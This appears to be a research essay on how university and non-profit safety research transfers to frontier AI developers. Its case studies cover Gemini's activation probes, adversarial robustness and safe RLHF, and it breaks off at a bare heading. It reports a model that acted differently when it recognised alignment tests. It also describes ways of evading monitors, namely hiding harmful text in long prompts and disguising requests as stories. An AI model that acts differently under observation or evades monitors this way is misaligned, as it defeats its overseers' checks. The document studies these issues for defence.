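People carry knowledge that never appears in a reference list, such as which published methods fail in practice. *Towards Industrial Convergence* (2025) cites an estimate by Ahmed and colleagues that 70% of new AI doctorates go straight into industry. Gnewuch and Ruas cite another study that found 25% of AI researchers at five leading institutions moved to industry.

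These figures cover all of AI and all kinds of company, so far fewer people go into safety work at frontier developers. For illustration, if 700 of 1,000 new PhD graduates go into industry, a tenth of those 700 join frontier developers, and a fifth of that group works on safety, then 14 of the 1,000 reach a safety team.

Hiring may also make the transfer of ideas harder to see. *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (2026), a review of research on scientific progress, summarises a study by Jurowetzki and colleagues of 143,000 AI researchers between 2000 and 2021. Moves from universities to companies became more common, and the longer researchers stayed in industry, the less cited and less novel their papers became. They may have had fewer new ideas, or they may have kept the best ones inside the company, in which case the public record would understate what they brought with them.

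Fellowships connect students to companies before anyone is hired. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic's fellowship gives participants four months of funding and mentoring on topics such as interpretability and robustness. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind also supply mentors to MATS, the programme that led the most papers in the conference count. Results from these projects can reach a company unusually quickly because mentors learn of them immediately.

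But the mentor may also have proposed the question. If a Berkeley student spends a summer at MATS working on an Anthropic researcher's idea, the paper could count as Berkeley's by the student's affiliation or as MATS's under the conference count's rules, and it might not appear among Anthropic's papers. The Future of Life Institute built its count on Zach Stein-Perlman's earlier *List of AI safety papers from companies 2023 2024*, which mostly ignores collaborations, including those through MATS.

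### When a method arrives with its inventor

Suppose a doctoral student develops a better activation probe, then joins a frontier developer and builds an improved version there. After the move, the student writes up the original work with three university co-authors and lists the company as an affiliation. Dividing credit equally among the authors gives the university 75%, while a first-author rule gives the company all of it. If the student had published before moving, the university would have received all the credit under either rule, even though the research and its effect on the company would have been the same.

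The inventor's current employer should not affect the forward transfer rate. If the probe in use is based on the university research, that paper counts as transferred. It is harder to decide how much counterfactual credit the paper deserves, because the company gained both a published method and a person who knew how to make it work.

Suppose the company would have had a 5% chance of deploying such a probe by a certain date without the university research, a 10% chance with the paper but not the student, and a 60% chance with both. The paper alone added 5 percentage points, and hiring the student added another 50. Someone judging the value of publication would credit the research with 5 points. A funder who paid for the student's whole doctorate could reasonably claim a share of all 55, although the company also contributed a salary, computing power and access to its models. Stein-Perlman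 thinks researchers deserve most of the credit for company safety work, since companies add pay and model access but also make their staff publish less.

The student might instead abandon the probe and become an excellent tester of dangerous capabilities. This would count as a failure in the forward transfer rate because no research result transferred, even though the university had trained somebody who improved frontier safety practice. A funder comparing university grants with other spending would need to account for that benefit separately.

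One could estimate the effect of hiring on adoption by comparing papers whose authors joined a developer with similar papers whose authors stayed in academia, but developers probably hire people whose methods they already plan to use. If the developer used methods from 10% of the first group and 2% of the second, hiring would probably explain only part of the 8-point difference, because the developer would have adopted some of the methods anyway. Separating the effect of hiring from that of existing plans would require evidence from inside the company, such as whether engineers had started work on a method before its inventor arrived.

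## Tracing a deployed safeguard back to its sources

Citation counts and hiring records start with research and look for signs that it reached a company. An investigator can also start with a safeguard that a company already uses and work back to the research behind it. This backward tracing has five steps:

1. Choose a safeguard in use.
2. List its technical ingredients.
3. Find the source of each ingredient, using papers, internal documents or interviews with the people who built it.
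4. Classify the sources, for example as universities, non-profits or companies.
5. Divide the credit among them.

The result estimates backward dependence but can't give a forward transfer rate, because the investigator never looks at the papers that led nowhere. Kostoff (1995), in *Federal Research Impact Assessment*, gave two reasons research sponsors prefer to trace backwards anyway. The data are easier to get, since hardly anyone follows research forward as it develops, and sponsors have little interest in examining work that may have gone nowhere.

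In the 1960s two parts of the US government used the method and reached nearly opposite conclusions about basic research.

### Project Hindsight

The US Defense Department studied whether its research spending had improved its weapons. The final report, *Project Hindsight* (Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, 1969), covers 20 military systems, including the Polaris and Minuteman missiles, two naval mines, a howitzer, a cargo aircraft and a navigation satellite.

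A team of scientists and engineers examined each system for science or technology that its predecessor had not used. They asked the people who had used each new idea where it came from, then interviewed that source, and continued until they reached the originator. They counted each new idea, together with the work that tested it, as one "event".

The teams documented 710 events and classed 91% as technology and 9% as science. Only 0.3%, or about two events, came from undirected research, which scientists do to extend knowledge rather than to solve an assigned problem.

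About 95% of the events came from work that the department had supported directly or indirectly. The department had spent about $10 billion on science and technology between 1945 and 1963, while industry and other federal agencies had spent about $6 billion. If every dollar had been equally useful for weapons, nearly 40% of the events would have come from their spending. Research aimed at a sponsor's problems may well be more useful to that sponsor, but the department had also chosen its own weapons as the cases.

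Scientists objected to the study. According to the *Physics Today* news report *Scientists Assail Hindsight, Agencies Mull Broader Study*, federal officials doubted that the study bore directly on the usefulness of basic research in general. The study's final report likewise stated that readers could not use its findings to judge the value of the total base of scientific knowledge.

The method helped keep basic research out of the results, partly because it compared each weapon with its predecessor. This removed everything the two had in common, such as Newton's laws and Maxwell's equations.

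The teams also looked mainly at work done after 1945, although they accepted some science from as early as 1935. By Project Hindsight's own figures, basic research on an assigned problem took about nine years to reach a weapon, while some undirected research took 20 years or more. A window of about 20 years would miss much of that slower research.

The teams gave every event the same weight, so the transistor counted the same as a technique for welding aluminium. They argued that a missile's guidance computer needs good capacitors and power supplies as well as transistors, and that each part is useless without the rest. A finished computer does need all its parts, but that doesn't make them equally hard to invent or replace.

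### TRACES

The National Science Foundation, which funds basic research, commissioned its own study. *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science (TRACES)* (1968) traced five innovations back to their origins: magnetic ferrites, the video tape recorder, the contraceptive pill, the electron microscope, and matrix isolation (a technique for trapping reactive molecules in a frozen gas). The investigators sorted events into nonmission research (done for understanding, without special regard to application), mission-oriented research, and development.

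About 70% of the events were nonmission research. The history of magnetic ferrites, which early computers used for memory, ran from crystal chemistry in 1895 to the first commercial use in the early 1950s. Project Hindsight's window would have excluded its first 40 years.

The longer window explains part of the difference between the two studies. In TRACES, 70% of the nonmission events happened at least 20 years before the innovation, compared with 38% of the mission-oriented ones. Out of every 100 events, 70 were nonmission, and 21 of those fell within the 20 years before the innovation. Between 19 and 30 of the other 30 events did too, depending on how many were late development work. A 20-year window would therefore have cut the nonmission share from 70% to between 41% and 53%.

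That is a large drop, but the remaining figure is still far above 0.3%. The choice of cases probably explains much of the remaining gap. The Defense Department studied improvements in familiar kinds of weapons, while the National Science Foundation chose new kinds of inventions, which were more likely to depend on recent science.

The results also depended on what counted as an event. In Project Hindsight, an event had to include a test of the idea, which favours engineering over discovery. The TRACES teams had more freedom in classifying events, so they could label a study of magnetic materials as nonmission even if the scientist had a telephone company's problems in mind. US Army researchers later used an even broader definition in *Critical Technology Events (CTEs)*, where an event can be anything from basic research to a product improvement, including an idea that the designers left out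 of the final weapon.

Each study also supported the case for its sponsor's budget. Kostoff observed that such studies typically credit the sponsor with some of the most important events. Frontier developers have a similar interest in claiming credit when their staff write the history of a safeguard, though they also have reasons to credit outsiders, such as scholarly convention and the wish to recruit them.

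### How an activation probe works

Google DeepMind has published enough about one of its safeguards for outsiders to try to trace its sources. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes activation probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. It reports that the findings informed the successful deployment of probes in the public versions of Gemini.

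A language model divides text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each layer of its network, the model represents every token as a list of numbers called activations. The simplest probe, a linear probe, multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results for each token, and averages over all the tokens:

f = (1/n) × (w·x₁ + w·x₂ + … + w·xₙ)

Here n is the number of tokens, xⱼ is the list of activations for token j at one layer, and w is the list of weights. The probe then calculates σ(f + b), where b is a learned constant and the function σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. If the result is above a chosen threshold, the system treats the prompt as suspicious.

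Suppose a model had only two activations per token and the weights were 2 and −1. Three tokens with activations (1, 0), (3, 1) and (0, 2) would score 2, 5 and −2, so f would be about 1.67. If b were −1, the probe would output σ(0.67), or about 0.66, and would flag the prompt at a threshold of 0.5.

To train a probe, engineers take prompts that people have labelled harmful or harmless, run them through the model, and save the activations. They then adjust w and b, but not the language model, until the probe's answers match the labels as closely as possible.

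Probes need little extra computation because they reuse activations that the model already computes to answer the user. Having a second language model read every prompt could double the computation if that model is as large as the first. Kramár and colleagues estimate that running their probes costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as running a language model classifier. Their chosen probe had a weighted error of 2.64% on the test data, compared with 2.04% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 3.71% for the smaller Flash-Lite. The weighting penalises false alarms on ordinary traffic most heavily, because real attacks are rare.

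### The problem of long inputs

Averaging a linear probe's scores across all tokens hides a short harmful passage in a long prompt. If 20 harmful tokens score 8 each and the other 9,980 tokens score −1 each, the average is −0.98, almost the same as the −1 it would be without the harmful passage. Gemini accepts prompts of about a million tokens, so an attacker could hide a harmful request in a large body of code.

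Researchers have tried several ways to fix this. Anthropic's version keeps a moving average and uses its highest value. An attention probe learns how much weight to give each token in the average. Kramár and colleagues took a weighted average over every stretch of ten tokens and used the highest, so that the rest of the prompt could not dilute a harmful passage. They trained all four probes below on short prompts only.

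| Probe | Short attacks missed | Attacks in long prompts missed | False alarms on ordinary long prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, plain average | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Linear, moving average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Attention | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention within ten-token windows | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |

The first three designs came from outside Google DeepMind or closely follow published ones. None was usable on long prompts without further work, because each missed most attacks or raised far too many false alarms. The company could instead have used an attention probe trained on long prompts, which worked about as well as the new design, with a weighted error of 2.38%, but cost 22 times as much to train.

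Even the best probes remained weak against attackers who adapted to them. The chosen probe missed 42% of harmful requests that another model had disguised as part of a story.

### Where the parts came from

Kramár and colleagues name a source for most of their ingredients, which makes them unusually easy to trace. Five ingredients cover the main design, and they are classified below by where each source's lead authors worked.

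Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio introduced the linear probe in 2016 at the University of Montreal. They wanted to find out what information each layer of a network contains, not to build a safeguard.

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), in work led from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, helped turn probes from a diagnostic tool into a safety monitor. In 2025, McKenzie and colleagues at LASR Labs, a nonprofit research programme, used probes to detect high-stakes conversations, and Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, then a nonprofit, used them to detect deception. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues at Anthropic proposed them as a way to detect misuse with little compute.

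Kantamneni and colleagues at MIT introduced the attention probe in 2025. Shabalin and Belrose of EleutherAI, a nonprofit, extended it to use several sets of attention weights at once.

A cascade runs a low-compute classifier on every input and sends only the uncertain cases to one that needs more compute. Paul Viola and Michael Jones, at the Mitsubishi Electric and Compaq research laboratories, used the idea in 2001 to find objects in images quickly. McKenzie's and Cunningham's teams later put a probe in front of a language model. In the Google DeepMind tests, a cascade that sent 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash had a lower error than either the probe or Flash alone, though the margins of error were wide.

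To handle long inputs, McKenzie's team used the highest average score among short stretches of text. Google DeepMind later combined this method with attention weighting.

| Ingredient | Universities | Non-profits | Companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Alain and Bengio | | |
| Probes as safety monitors | | Zou and colleagues; McKenzie and colleagues; Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues | Cunningham and colleagues |
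| Attention weighting | Kantamneni and colleagues | Shabalin and Belrose | |
| Cascade | | McKenzie and colleagues | Viola and Jones; Cunningham and colleagues |
| Long inputs | | McKenzie and colleagues | Kramár and colleagues |

This is the history of a published design, which may differ from the system in Gemini. A company can use research findings without adopting every part of a design, so the production version might use another probe or leave out the cascade. The attacks that Google DeepMind used to test the probes come from robustness research and have a separate history.

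### Three ways to divide the credit

If each ingredient receives a fifth of the credit, the investigator can split that fifth equally among the ingredient's sources, give it all to the earliest source, or give it all to whoever took the last step before deployment.

| Rule | Universities | Non-profits | Companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split within each ingredient | 30% | 42% | 28% |
| First source | 40% | 40% | 20% |
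| Last step | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Universities receive 1.5 out of 5 under the equal split, with all the credit for the linear probe and half the credit for attention weighting. They receive nothing under the last-step rule, because Google's own staff built the production system. That rule would give universities nothing for any safeguard a company builds itself, however much of the design came from their papers.

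Kostoff gave a reason to be sceptical of crediting an innovation mainly to its last step. In the histories he reviewed, an innovation had to wait until researchers in many fields had built up enough knowledge, after which many people could have produced it. The entrepreneur who did so made it happen sooner, but a lack of entrepreneurs was probably not the main constraint.

The Gemini work offers some evidence for this view. Kramár and colleagues gave an ordinary attention probe to AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that uses a language model to rewrite and improve programs. AlphaEvolve tried about 2,500 designs, and in both of the designs the team selected, it had independently arrived at something like MultiMax, a probe the team had invented that uses the highest-scoring token instead of an average. This suggests that the improvement was not hard to find once the attention probe existed.

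But the last step also involves a lot of work that research papers don't describe, and a method can't protect anyone until that work is done. The Gemini paper has seven authors, and its acknowledgements name 15 other people who worked on adding probes to the production system.

The first-source rule has a different weakness, because almost every idea has an earlier source. A linear probe is a form of logistic regression, a statistical method decades older than the 2016 paper. Taking the highest value among short stretches of text also has precedents, and Kramár and colleagues cite one by Collobert and colleagues, a 2011 paper on language processing. Its lead author worked at NEC Laboratories, so tracing the idea to that paper would move a fifth of the credit from non-profits to companies.

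Joint papers also make the classification harder. Non-profits led the work behind the first sources for safety monitoring and long inputs, but both sources had university co-authors. Counting every paper with a university author as academic would raise the academic share under the first-source rule from 40% to 80%.

The MIT paper on attention probes also had a co-author at Google DeepMind, Neel Nanda, and another co-author, Joshua Engels, later moved there from MIT. Both helped write the Gemini paper. The company almost certainly learned of attention probes from them rather than from a literature search, but a citation count would show the same link either way.

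The list of ingredients also depends on judgement. Google DeepMind trained its probes with AdamW, a standard method, developed at the University of Freiburg, for adjusting a network's weights. Adding AdamW as a sixth ingredient would raise the university share under the equal split from 30% to 42%. An investigator who includes it could also include the transformer, the programming language and the chips.

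Kostoff called the division of costs and benefits in such cases "a very difficult and highly arbitrary process". An investigator should therefore report the results under several rules. In this case, the equal split and the first-source rule both assign at least 70% of the credit to sources outside companies, and Google DeepMind's share is 10% under one and zero under the other. The rules differ more in how they divide the outside credit between universities and non-profits.

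### Interpretability in system cards

Kramár and colleagues note that developers' system cards now routinely describe classifiers run on prompts and answers. Some cards also describe interpretability methods that help the developer decide whether a model is ready for release.

Anthropic's September 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 reports that the model often remarked during alignment tests that a scenario looked artificial, which raised the possibility that it would behave worse in real use. Anthropic's researchers identified internal activity associated with recognising a test, suppressed it, and reran some of the tests. Misbehaviour became more common in some cases. The experiment gave the company evidence that its ordinary tests could not provide, but outsiders can't tell how much the experiment influenced the decision to release the model.

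One of the tools in this work was the sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks a model's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at any time. The underlying idea, sparse coding, dates to at least 1996, when Bruno Olshausen and David Field at Cornell University used it to explain how the brain's visual system might represent images. In autumn 2023, two teams published work applying sparse autoencoders to language models within weeks of each other. One was Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues, working outside the frontier developers, and the other was at Anthropic.

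Cornell would get credit for the sparse autoencoder under the first-source rule, and Anthropic would get it under the last-step rule. The outside team's paper probably deserves little counterfactual credit for Anthropic's use of the method, because Anthropic was about to publish its own version. But Cunningham, a member of that team, later joined Anthropic and led its 2025 work on probes that need little compute, so the outside research may have mattered more by preparing a future employee than by supplying a method.

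### Which way the biases run

The most basic bias is that investigators trace only successes, so a history of the Gemini probes makes academic interpretability look productive no matter how many other papers the field produced. A comparison group would help. Kostoff describes a US National Cancer Institute study of advances in cancer research that followed the approach of TRACES but added control sets of papers. An investigator studying probes could match each source with another paper from the same year with a similar topic and citation count, then ask developers whether they had used the matched paper. If they had used many of the matched papers too, the traced sources would look less exceptional, and the forward transfer rate would probably be higher than a list of famous successes suggests.

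Developers also choose which safeguards to describe. Google DeepMind, for example, presented its probes as a case study for other developers. Suppose a developer has ten equally important safeguards and describes four of them. If universities deserve 30% of the credit for those four but only 10% for the other six, their true share is 18%, so the published cases overstate it. Published cases could also understate the share if companies don't describe safeguards they copied almost entirely from public work.

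Even when a safeguard did draw on a source, the company may not have needed that source. Engineers looking for a monitor that needs little compute might well have tried logistic regression on activations without reading Alain and Bengio. If the 2016 paper and the work that followed it brought the Gemini probes forward by six months, their counterfactual credit is the value of having that protection six months earlier, not the value of the safeguard over its whole life.

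Traces also miss contributions, which makes research look less important than it was. Kostoff found that none of the published retrospective studies accounted for the cumulative indirect effects of basic research. One such effect is the education of the engineers who build a safeguard. Traces can also miss sources that nobody wrote down. Project Hindsight found that ideas moved from science to technology, and from technology to weapons, largely through personal contact.

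### Estimating the sources that nobody found

Project Hindsight's teams usually had about three months for each system and knew they had missed a lot. Their informed guess was that the 710 events they identified were between a third and a half of what a more exhaustive search would have found, which implies a total of about 1,400 to 2,100. Their guesses for individual systems ranged from 20% coverage for the cargo aircraft to more than 95% for the naval mines.

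Two independent lists of sources allow a calculation instead. Ecologists use the same method to estimate animal populations. They catch some animals, mark and release them, then catch a second group and count how many are already marked.

For a safeguard, the investigator could compile one list from citations and another by interviewing the engineers, such as the 15 people in the Gemini paper's acknowledgements. Then

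estimated total = (size of list one × size of list two) / overlap.

In an invented example, the citations yield 12 sources, the interviews yield 10, and six sources are on both lists. The interviews found six of the 12 sources from the citations, which suggests that interviews find about half of all sources. The total would then be about 20, twice the 10 found in interviews. The two lists contain 16 different sources (12 + 10 − 6), so about four would be missing from both.

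Splitting the lists by type shows how the missing sources could change the academic share. The figures below are again invented and add up to the same totals.

| Type of source | Citations | Interviews | Both | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University | 8 | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Other | 4 | 6 | 2 | 12 |

Universities supply 67% of the sources on the citation list, 50% of those on the two lists combined, and 40% after correcting for sources that both lists missed. Relying on citations alone overstates the importance of universities in this example because the other sources were less likely to publish.

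With so few sources the estimate is rough. If the overlap had been four instead of six, the estimated total would have been 30, and with an overlap of eight it would have been 15. Statisticians often use a version that is less biased in small samples:

estimated total = (size of list one + 1) × (size of list two + 1) / (overlap + 1) − 1.

This gives 19.4 for the first example, and it still gives an answer if the lists have nothing in common.

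The method assumes that being on one list does not make a source more or less likely to be on the other. This assumption fails if the engineers prepare for their interviews by rereading their own paper's reference list. The lists will then overlap too much, which makes the estimate of the total number of sources too low.

Fame causes the same problem even when the lists are compiled separately. Suppose a safeguard has 40 sources, of which 10 are famous and 30 are obscure. Each famous source has a 90% chance of appearing on each list, and each obscure source has a 20% chance. Each list will contain about 15 sources, and about 9.3 will be on both. The formula then estimates about 24 sources, missing about 16 of the 40. Estimating famous and obscure sources separately would reduce the error, if the investigator could tell them apart in advance.

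The estimate will be too high if the two lists have little overlap. This can happen when engineers cite papers out of courtesy but talk in interviews mainly about advice from colleagues. An investigator can look for this problem by checking whether the lists contain different kinds of source, as they do in the table above.

Both lists must also use the same definition of a source. If the citation list includes every paper in the history of cascades and the engineers name only the one they copied, the overlap will be small because the lists measure different things. The method can't recover an influence that could not appear on either list, such as a conference conversation that an engineer has forgotten.

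## What robustness and safe reinforcement learning research contributed

Tracing a safeguard back to the research behind it finds only research that worked. To learn what a typical project achieves, an investigator has to examine a whole field, including its failures, and see what reached frontier developers. Robustness is a good field for this because its researchers have written frankly about its failures. Safe reinforcement learning has a method that closely fits what developers say they want, but there is little public sign that they use it.

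### The small-perturbation problem

Robustness researchers have worked most on stopping tiny changes to an image from fooling a classifier. Nicholas Carlini, a computer security researcher, explained this problem to AI alignment researchers in a talk called *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*. A leading model recognised a photo of a cat with 88% confidence. After changes too small for a person to notice, it classified the photo as guacamole with 99% confidence.

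The standard test uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, such as cats, horses and trucks. Every colour value in a picture lies between 0 and 255, and the attacker may change each one by at most 8. A model's clean accuracy is the share of unaltered pictures it classifies correctly, and its robust accuracy is the share it classifies correctly under attack. Researchers usually measure robust accuracy with AutoAttack, a fixed set of strong attacks.

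The main defence is adversarial training. Ordinary training adjusts a model's weights θ to reduce its average error on the training pictures. Adversarial training reduces the average of the worst error that an attacker could cause:

minimise over θ the average of [ max over δ of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ], with every |δᵢ| ≤ 8/255.

Here x is a picture with its colour values rescaled to run from 0 to 1, y is its correct label, δ is the attacker's change, f_θ is the model and L measures the error. For each picture, the computer searches for the most damaging change it can make, then adjusts the model to label the changed picture correctly. According to *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024), the usual method makes each training step take about nine times as much computation.

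As Carlini has said, nobody worries about an image classifier mistaking a cat for guacamole. Researchers chose the problem because it is precisely defined and easy to score, and because a model that fails against such a restricted attacker is unlikely to withstand one with fewer restrictions. A solution would therefore reduce catastrophic risk only if it carried over to more dangerous systems.

### Over nine thousand papers

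Carlini concluded that researchers in the field had written over nine thousand papers in ten years and made very limited progress on this one small problem. He supported this in the talk with examples of both weak and strong work.

The weak example was a defence published that year at a leading security conference. Carlini changed one character in the researchers' own test code, and the model's accuracy under attack fell to 5%, against 92% on unaltered pictures. He had already written in a 2020 blog post, *Are adversarial example defenses improving*, that the rate at which top conferences accepted broken defences was concerning, though he still supported the research direction. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, agree that later tests exposed flaws in most of the newly proposed rule-of-thumb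 defences. The attacks that broke a defence often already existed when its inventors published it, so better testing would have caught the problem.

To assess the strong work, Carlini looked at the record for robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. In 2020 it seemed to be rising steadily, and extending the line would have put it at around 90% by the time of the talk, about four years later, but it levelled off. Bartoldson and colleagues found a record of 71% and raised it to 74%. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists 98 robust models for this test, the best of which reaches 75.28%. None is newer than 2024.

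The plateau is partly due to flaws in the test. Bartoldson and colleagues ran a small study with people and estimated that human performance also levels off near 90%, although Carlini remarked that any five-year-old could solve the problem. In about a tenth of the altered pictures, the attack had changed the image so much that its original label no longer fit. If 90% is the real ceiling, the rise from 71% to 75% closed about a fifth of the remaining gap. Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that matching human performance with existing methods would take about 10³⁰ calculations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end chips, so adding computing power alone is not a practical way to close the rest.

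Robust models are also less accurate on pictures that haven't been attacked. The average model on Bunzel's list has an accuracy of 87.5% on these pictures, about 7.6 percentage points below a normally trained model of the same or a similar design. A company would be reluctant to accept that loss when the average model on the list still fails on nearly half of attacked pictures.

Attempts to make image classifiers robust stalled, but the figure of nine thousand papers probably overstates how much effort went into them. Carlini kept a public list of papers on adversarial examples, which had 13,697 entries when it stopped in September 2025, according to Waseda University's *New pages*. A group at Waseda has continued the list with a classifier trained on the original entries, and had added 2,806 papers by September 1, 2026. The additions for August 2026 include work on malware detectors, robots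 and prompt injection, and many propose attacks instead of defences. If Carlini's list was similarly broad, only some of the nine thousand papers were attempts to make image classifiers robust.

### Language models are harder to defend

Javier Rando, Jie Zhang, Carlini and Florian Tramèr extended this pessimism to language models in *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, a 2025 paper presented at ICML 2026. They argue that the field has moved to problems that are harder to define, solve and evaluate.

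Whether an image classifier has mistaken a cat for guacamole is a matter of fact, but even people struggle to judge whether a language model's answer is harmful. A non-expert, for example, may not be able to tell whether instructions for a bomb would work. Attacks on images can also be limited by a rule that colour values may change by at most 8, which keeps the altered picture close to the original. Attacks on language models have no such natural limit, because the model should withhold dangerous instructions whatever the prompt looks like.

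Defenders cannot easily search for the worst case without a precise goal or a limit on the attacker. Computers can find near-worst changes to a picture automatically, which makes adversarial training possible. For language models, Rando and colleagues report that skilled people still find stronger attacks than automated methods do. Defenders therefore train mainly against attacks they already know.

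Testing a defence is harder too. Researchers commonly use a second language model to judge whether an answer is harmful, and many such judges count any answer other than a refusal as a successful attack, even if the answer is useless. A defence that includes a filter similar to the judge can get a nearly perfect score while missing everything the judge misses. Companies also update their models without announcing it, so nobody can repeat the test later. Carlini said in the talk that checking an image defence takes two days, and doubted that anyone knew how to check a defence for a language model.

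Schwinn and colleagues describe robustness in terms that make the difficulty clearer. Let D be the most an attacker could change a model's output. A successful attack proves that D is at least a certain size, and a mathematical certificate proves that it is at most a certain size, so

largest change found by attack ≤ D ≤ limit proved by certificate.

For small image models, researchers can calculate both an upper bound on robustness, using attacks, and a lower bound, using certificates. For large language models, automated attacks are weak and certificates are mostly infeasible, so the gap between the bounds is wide. If a language model withstands every test, it may be secure, or the tests may have been too weak.

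Rando and colleagues discuss several reasonable objections to this pessimism. The new problems may look harder only because researchers have moved from toy problems to real security. Preventing jailbreaks may also be simpler in one respect, because a language model should never give out working instructions for certain weapons, whereas an image classifier has to recognise when "guacamole" is the right answer. Adam Gleave of the research nonprofit FAR.AI asked Carlini whether text might be easier to defend than images, since it offers far fewer possible inputs. Carlini agreed it might be, but thought checking the defence would still be much harder.

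The most important objection is that newer models are measurably harder to attack than older ones. Rando and colleagues accept that this is probably true in general, but say worst-case security has barely improved. The two sides therefore disagree less about the facts than about which attackers matter. A defence that stops ordinary users but not experts is valuable if most would-be attackers have little skill, but much less valuable if one expert can publish a method for everyone else to use.

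### What developers took from robustness research

The small-perturbation problem has no complete solution yet, so there is none to transfer. But a field can also contribute partial solutions, ways of testing and warnings about what does not work.

Adversarial training has transferred from image models to language models in a weaker form. Google DeepMind's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) covers fine-tuning Gemini on prompt injections and combining this training with other defences. As with images, the developer trains the model on inputs designed to make it fail, but the method no longer includes the search for the worst case within a fixed limit, which was its original rationale.

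Input filters owe less to robustness research. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a prototype that used trained filters on Claude 3.5 Sonnet's prompts and answers to block material about chemical weapons. Adding examples from automated red-teaming improved the main filters. The researchers left such examples out of some other experiments because the supposedly harmless ones were too similar to the forbidden material and made the training data noisier. Robustness research plausibly influenced this way of training a filter, but filters themselves are older. People were studying how to get spam past them by 2004, a decade before the small-perturbation problem became popular.

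The field's influence on testing is easier to see. Early defences looked good because their inventors tested them against attacks that weren't designed to defeat them. Robustness researchers responded by writing guidelines for adaptive evaluation, in which the tester knows how the defence works and designs the attack around it. Schwinn and colleagues report that following a few of these principles was enough to break most defences. The guidelines also included checks on the test itself. For instance, more computing power should not make an attack less successful, and an attacker with no limits should always succeed against an image classifier. If either check fails, the test is probably faulty.

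Google DeepMind's work on Gemini follows the same pattern, with one round of tests using non-adaptive attacks and another using adaptive ones. Anthropic has let outsiders attack its filters. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Persic and colleagues (2026) credit red-teamers supported by the security company HackerOne, and testers from FAR.AI and from British and American government institutes. The British institute, the AI Security Institute, proposes five principles for this kind of work in *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*, reasoning that clear problem statements and evaluations have sped up progress elsewhere in machine learning.

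Robustness researchers deserve only part of the credit for these habits. Computer security specialists were attacking their own systems long before anyone fooled an image classifier, and the rule that a defence should not depend on keeping its design secret comes from cryptography. Frontier developers employ security specialists and would probably have adopted worst-case testing without robustness research. The more distinctive contribution of robustness research was to show how often machine learning defences pass careless tests and how to design better tests.

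Warnings are the hardest contribution to trace, because a warning succeeds when a company decides not to do something. A developer that expects any single classifier to fail will add monitoring, account checks and rapid response instead of relying on one. Rando and colleagues say that companies increasingly use complex systems of defences because robust guarantees have proved so difficult. That suggests the field's failures influenced practice, though it doesn't identify any particular decision. Rando and Carlini have since joined Anthropic, so at least one frontier developer now employs researchers who gave the warning. They still have reservations about layered defences, because they think complexity and secrecy make these systems harder for outsiders to test, and that some of the apparent gain in safety may involve a loss of understanding.

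### Constrained reinforcement learning

Safe reinforcement learning has a cleaner mathematical core: maximise expected reward J_R(π) while keeping expected cost J_C(π) at or below the cap d. The usual way to solve this is to turn the cap into a price. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) gives the Lagrangian form, which in this notation is

L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ (J_C(π) − d), with λ ≥ 0.

The multiplier λ sets how much each unit of cost reduces L. Training alternates between changing the behaviour π to increase L and adjusting λ, raising it if the cost is above the cap and lowering it if the cost is below.

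Suppose a warehouse robot can use a fast routine that moves 100 parcels a day with six collisions, or a careful one that moves 80 with one collision. The cap is two collisions a day. At λ = 2, the fast routine scores 100 − 2 × 4 = 92 and the careful one scores 80 + 2 × 1 = 82, so the robot chooses the fast routine and exceeds the cap. Training then raises λ. At λ = 5, the scores are 80 and 85, and the robot switches to the careful routine. The designers don't have to guess how many parcels a collision is worth, because training finds a large enough penalty.

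Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, applied this method to language models at Peking University. They believed they were the first to combine safe reinforcement learning with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Their procedure had three stages:

1. Crowdworkers checked each answer against 14 categories of harm, then ranked pairs of answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness.
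2. The researchers trained a reward model on the helpfulness rankings and a cost model on the harmlessness rankings and safety labels.
3. They trained the language model to earn a high reward while keeping its expected cost under a limit, adjusting λ as they went.

Human evaluators found Alpaca-7B, a small chatbot, both more helpful and less harmful after three rounds of fine-tuning. Crowdworkers ranked helpfulness and harmlessness separately, so they didn't have to decide whether a helpful but dangerous answer was better than a safe refusal.

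This method is weak against catastrophic risk because it limits an average. Dai and colleagues started with the stricter goal that no answer should have a cost above zero, but replaced it because reinforcement learning could not easily guarantee that for every possible answer. Suppose a harmless answer has a cost of −1, a usable recipe for a pathogen has a cost of 500, and the cap on the average is 0. A model that gives out the recipe once in every 1,000 answers has an average cost of about −0.5, which is within the cap.

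Later researchers have tried to fix this. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes one successor that replaces the limit on average cost with a high-confidence guarantee and another that constrains the whole distribution of costs. Its own method balances reward against cost while the model writes its answer, without changing the trained model. Some experiments in this field are tiny by industry standards. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested constrained training on a language model with 70 million parameters, using a single consumer graphics card. A frontier developer would have to test whether such a method works on a model thousands of times larger.

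### Do frontier developers use it?

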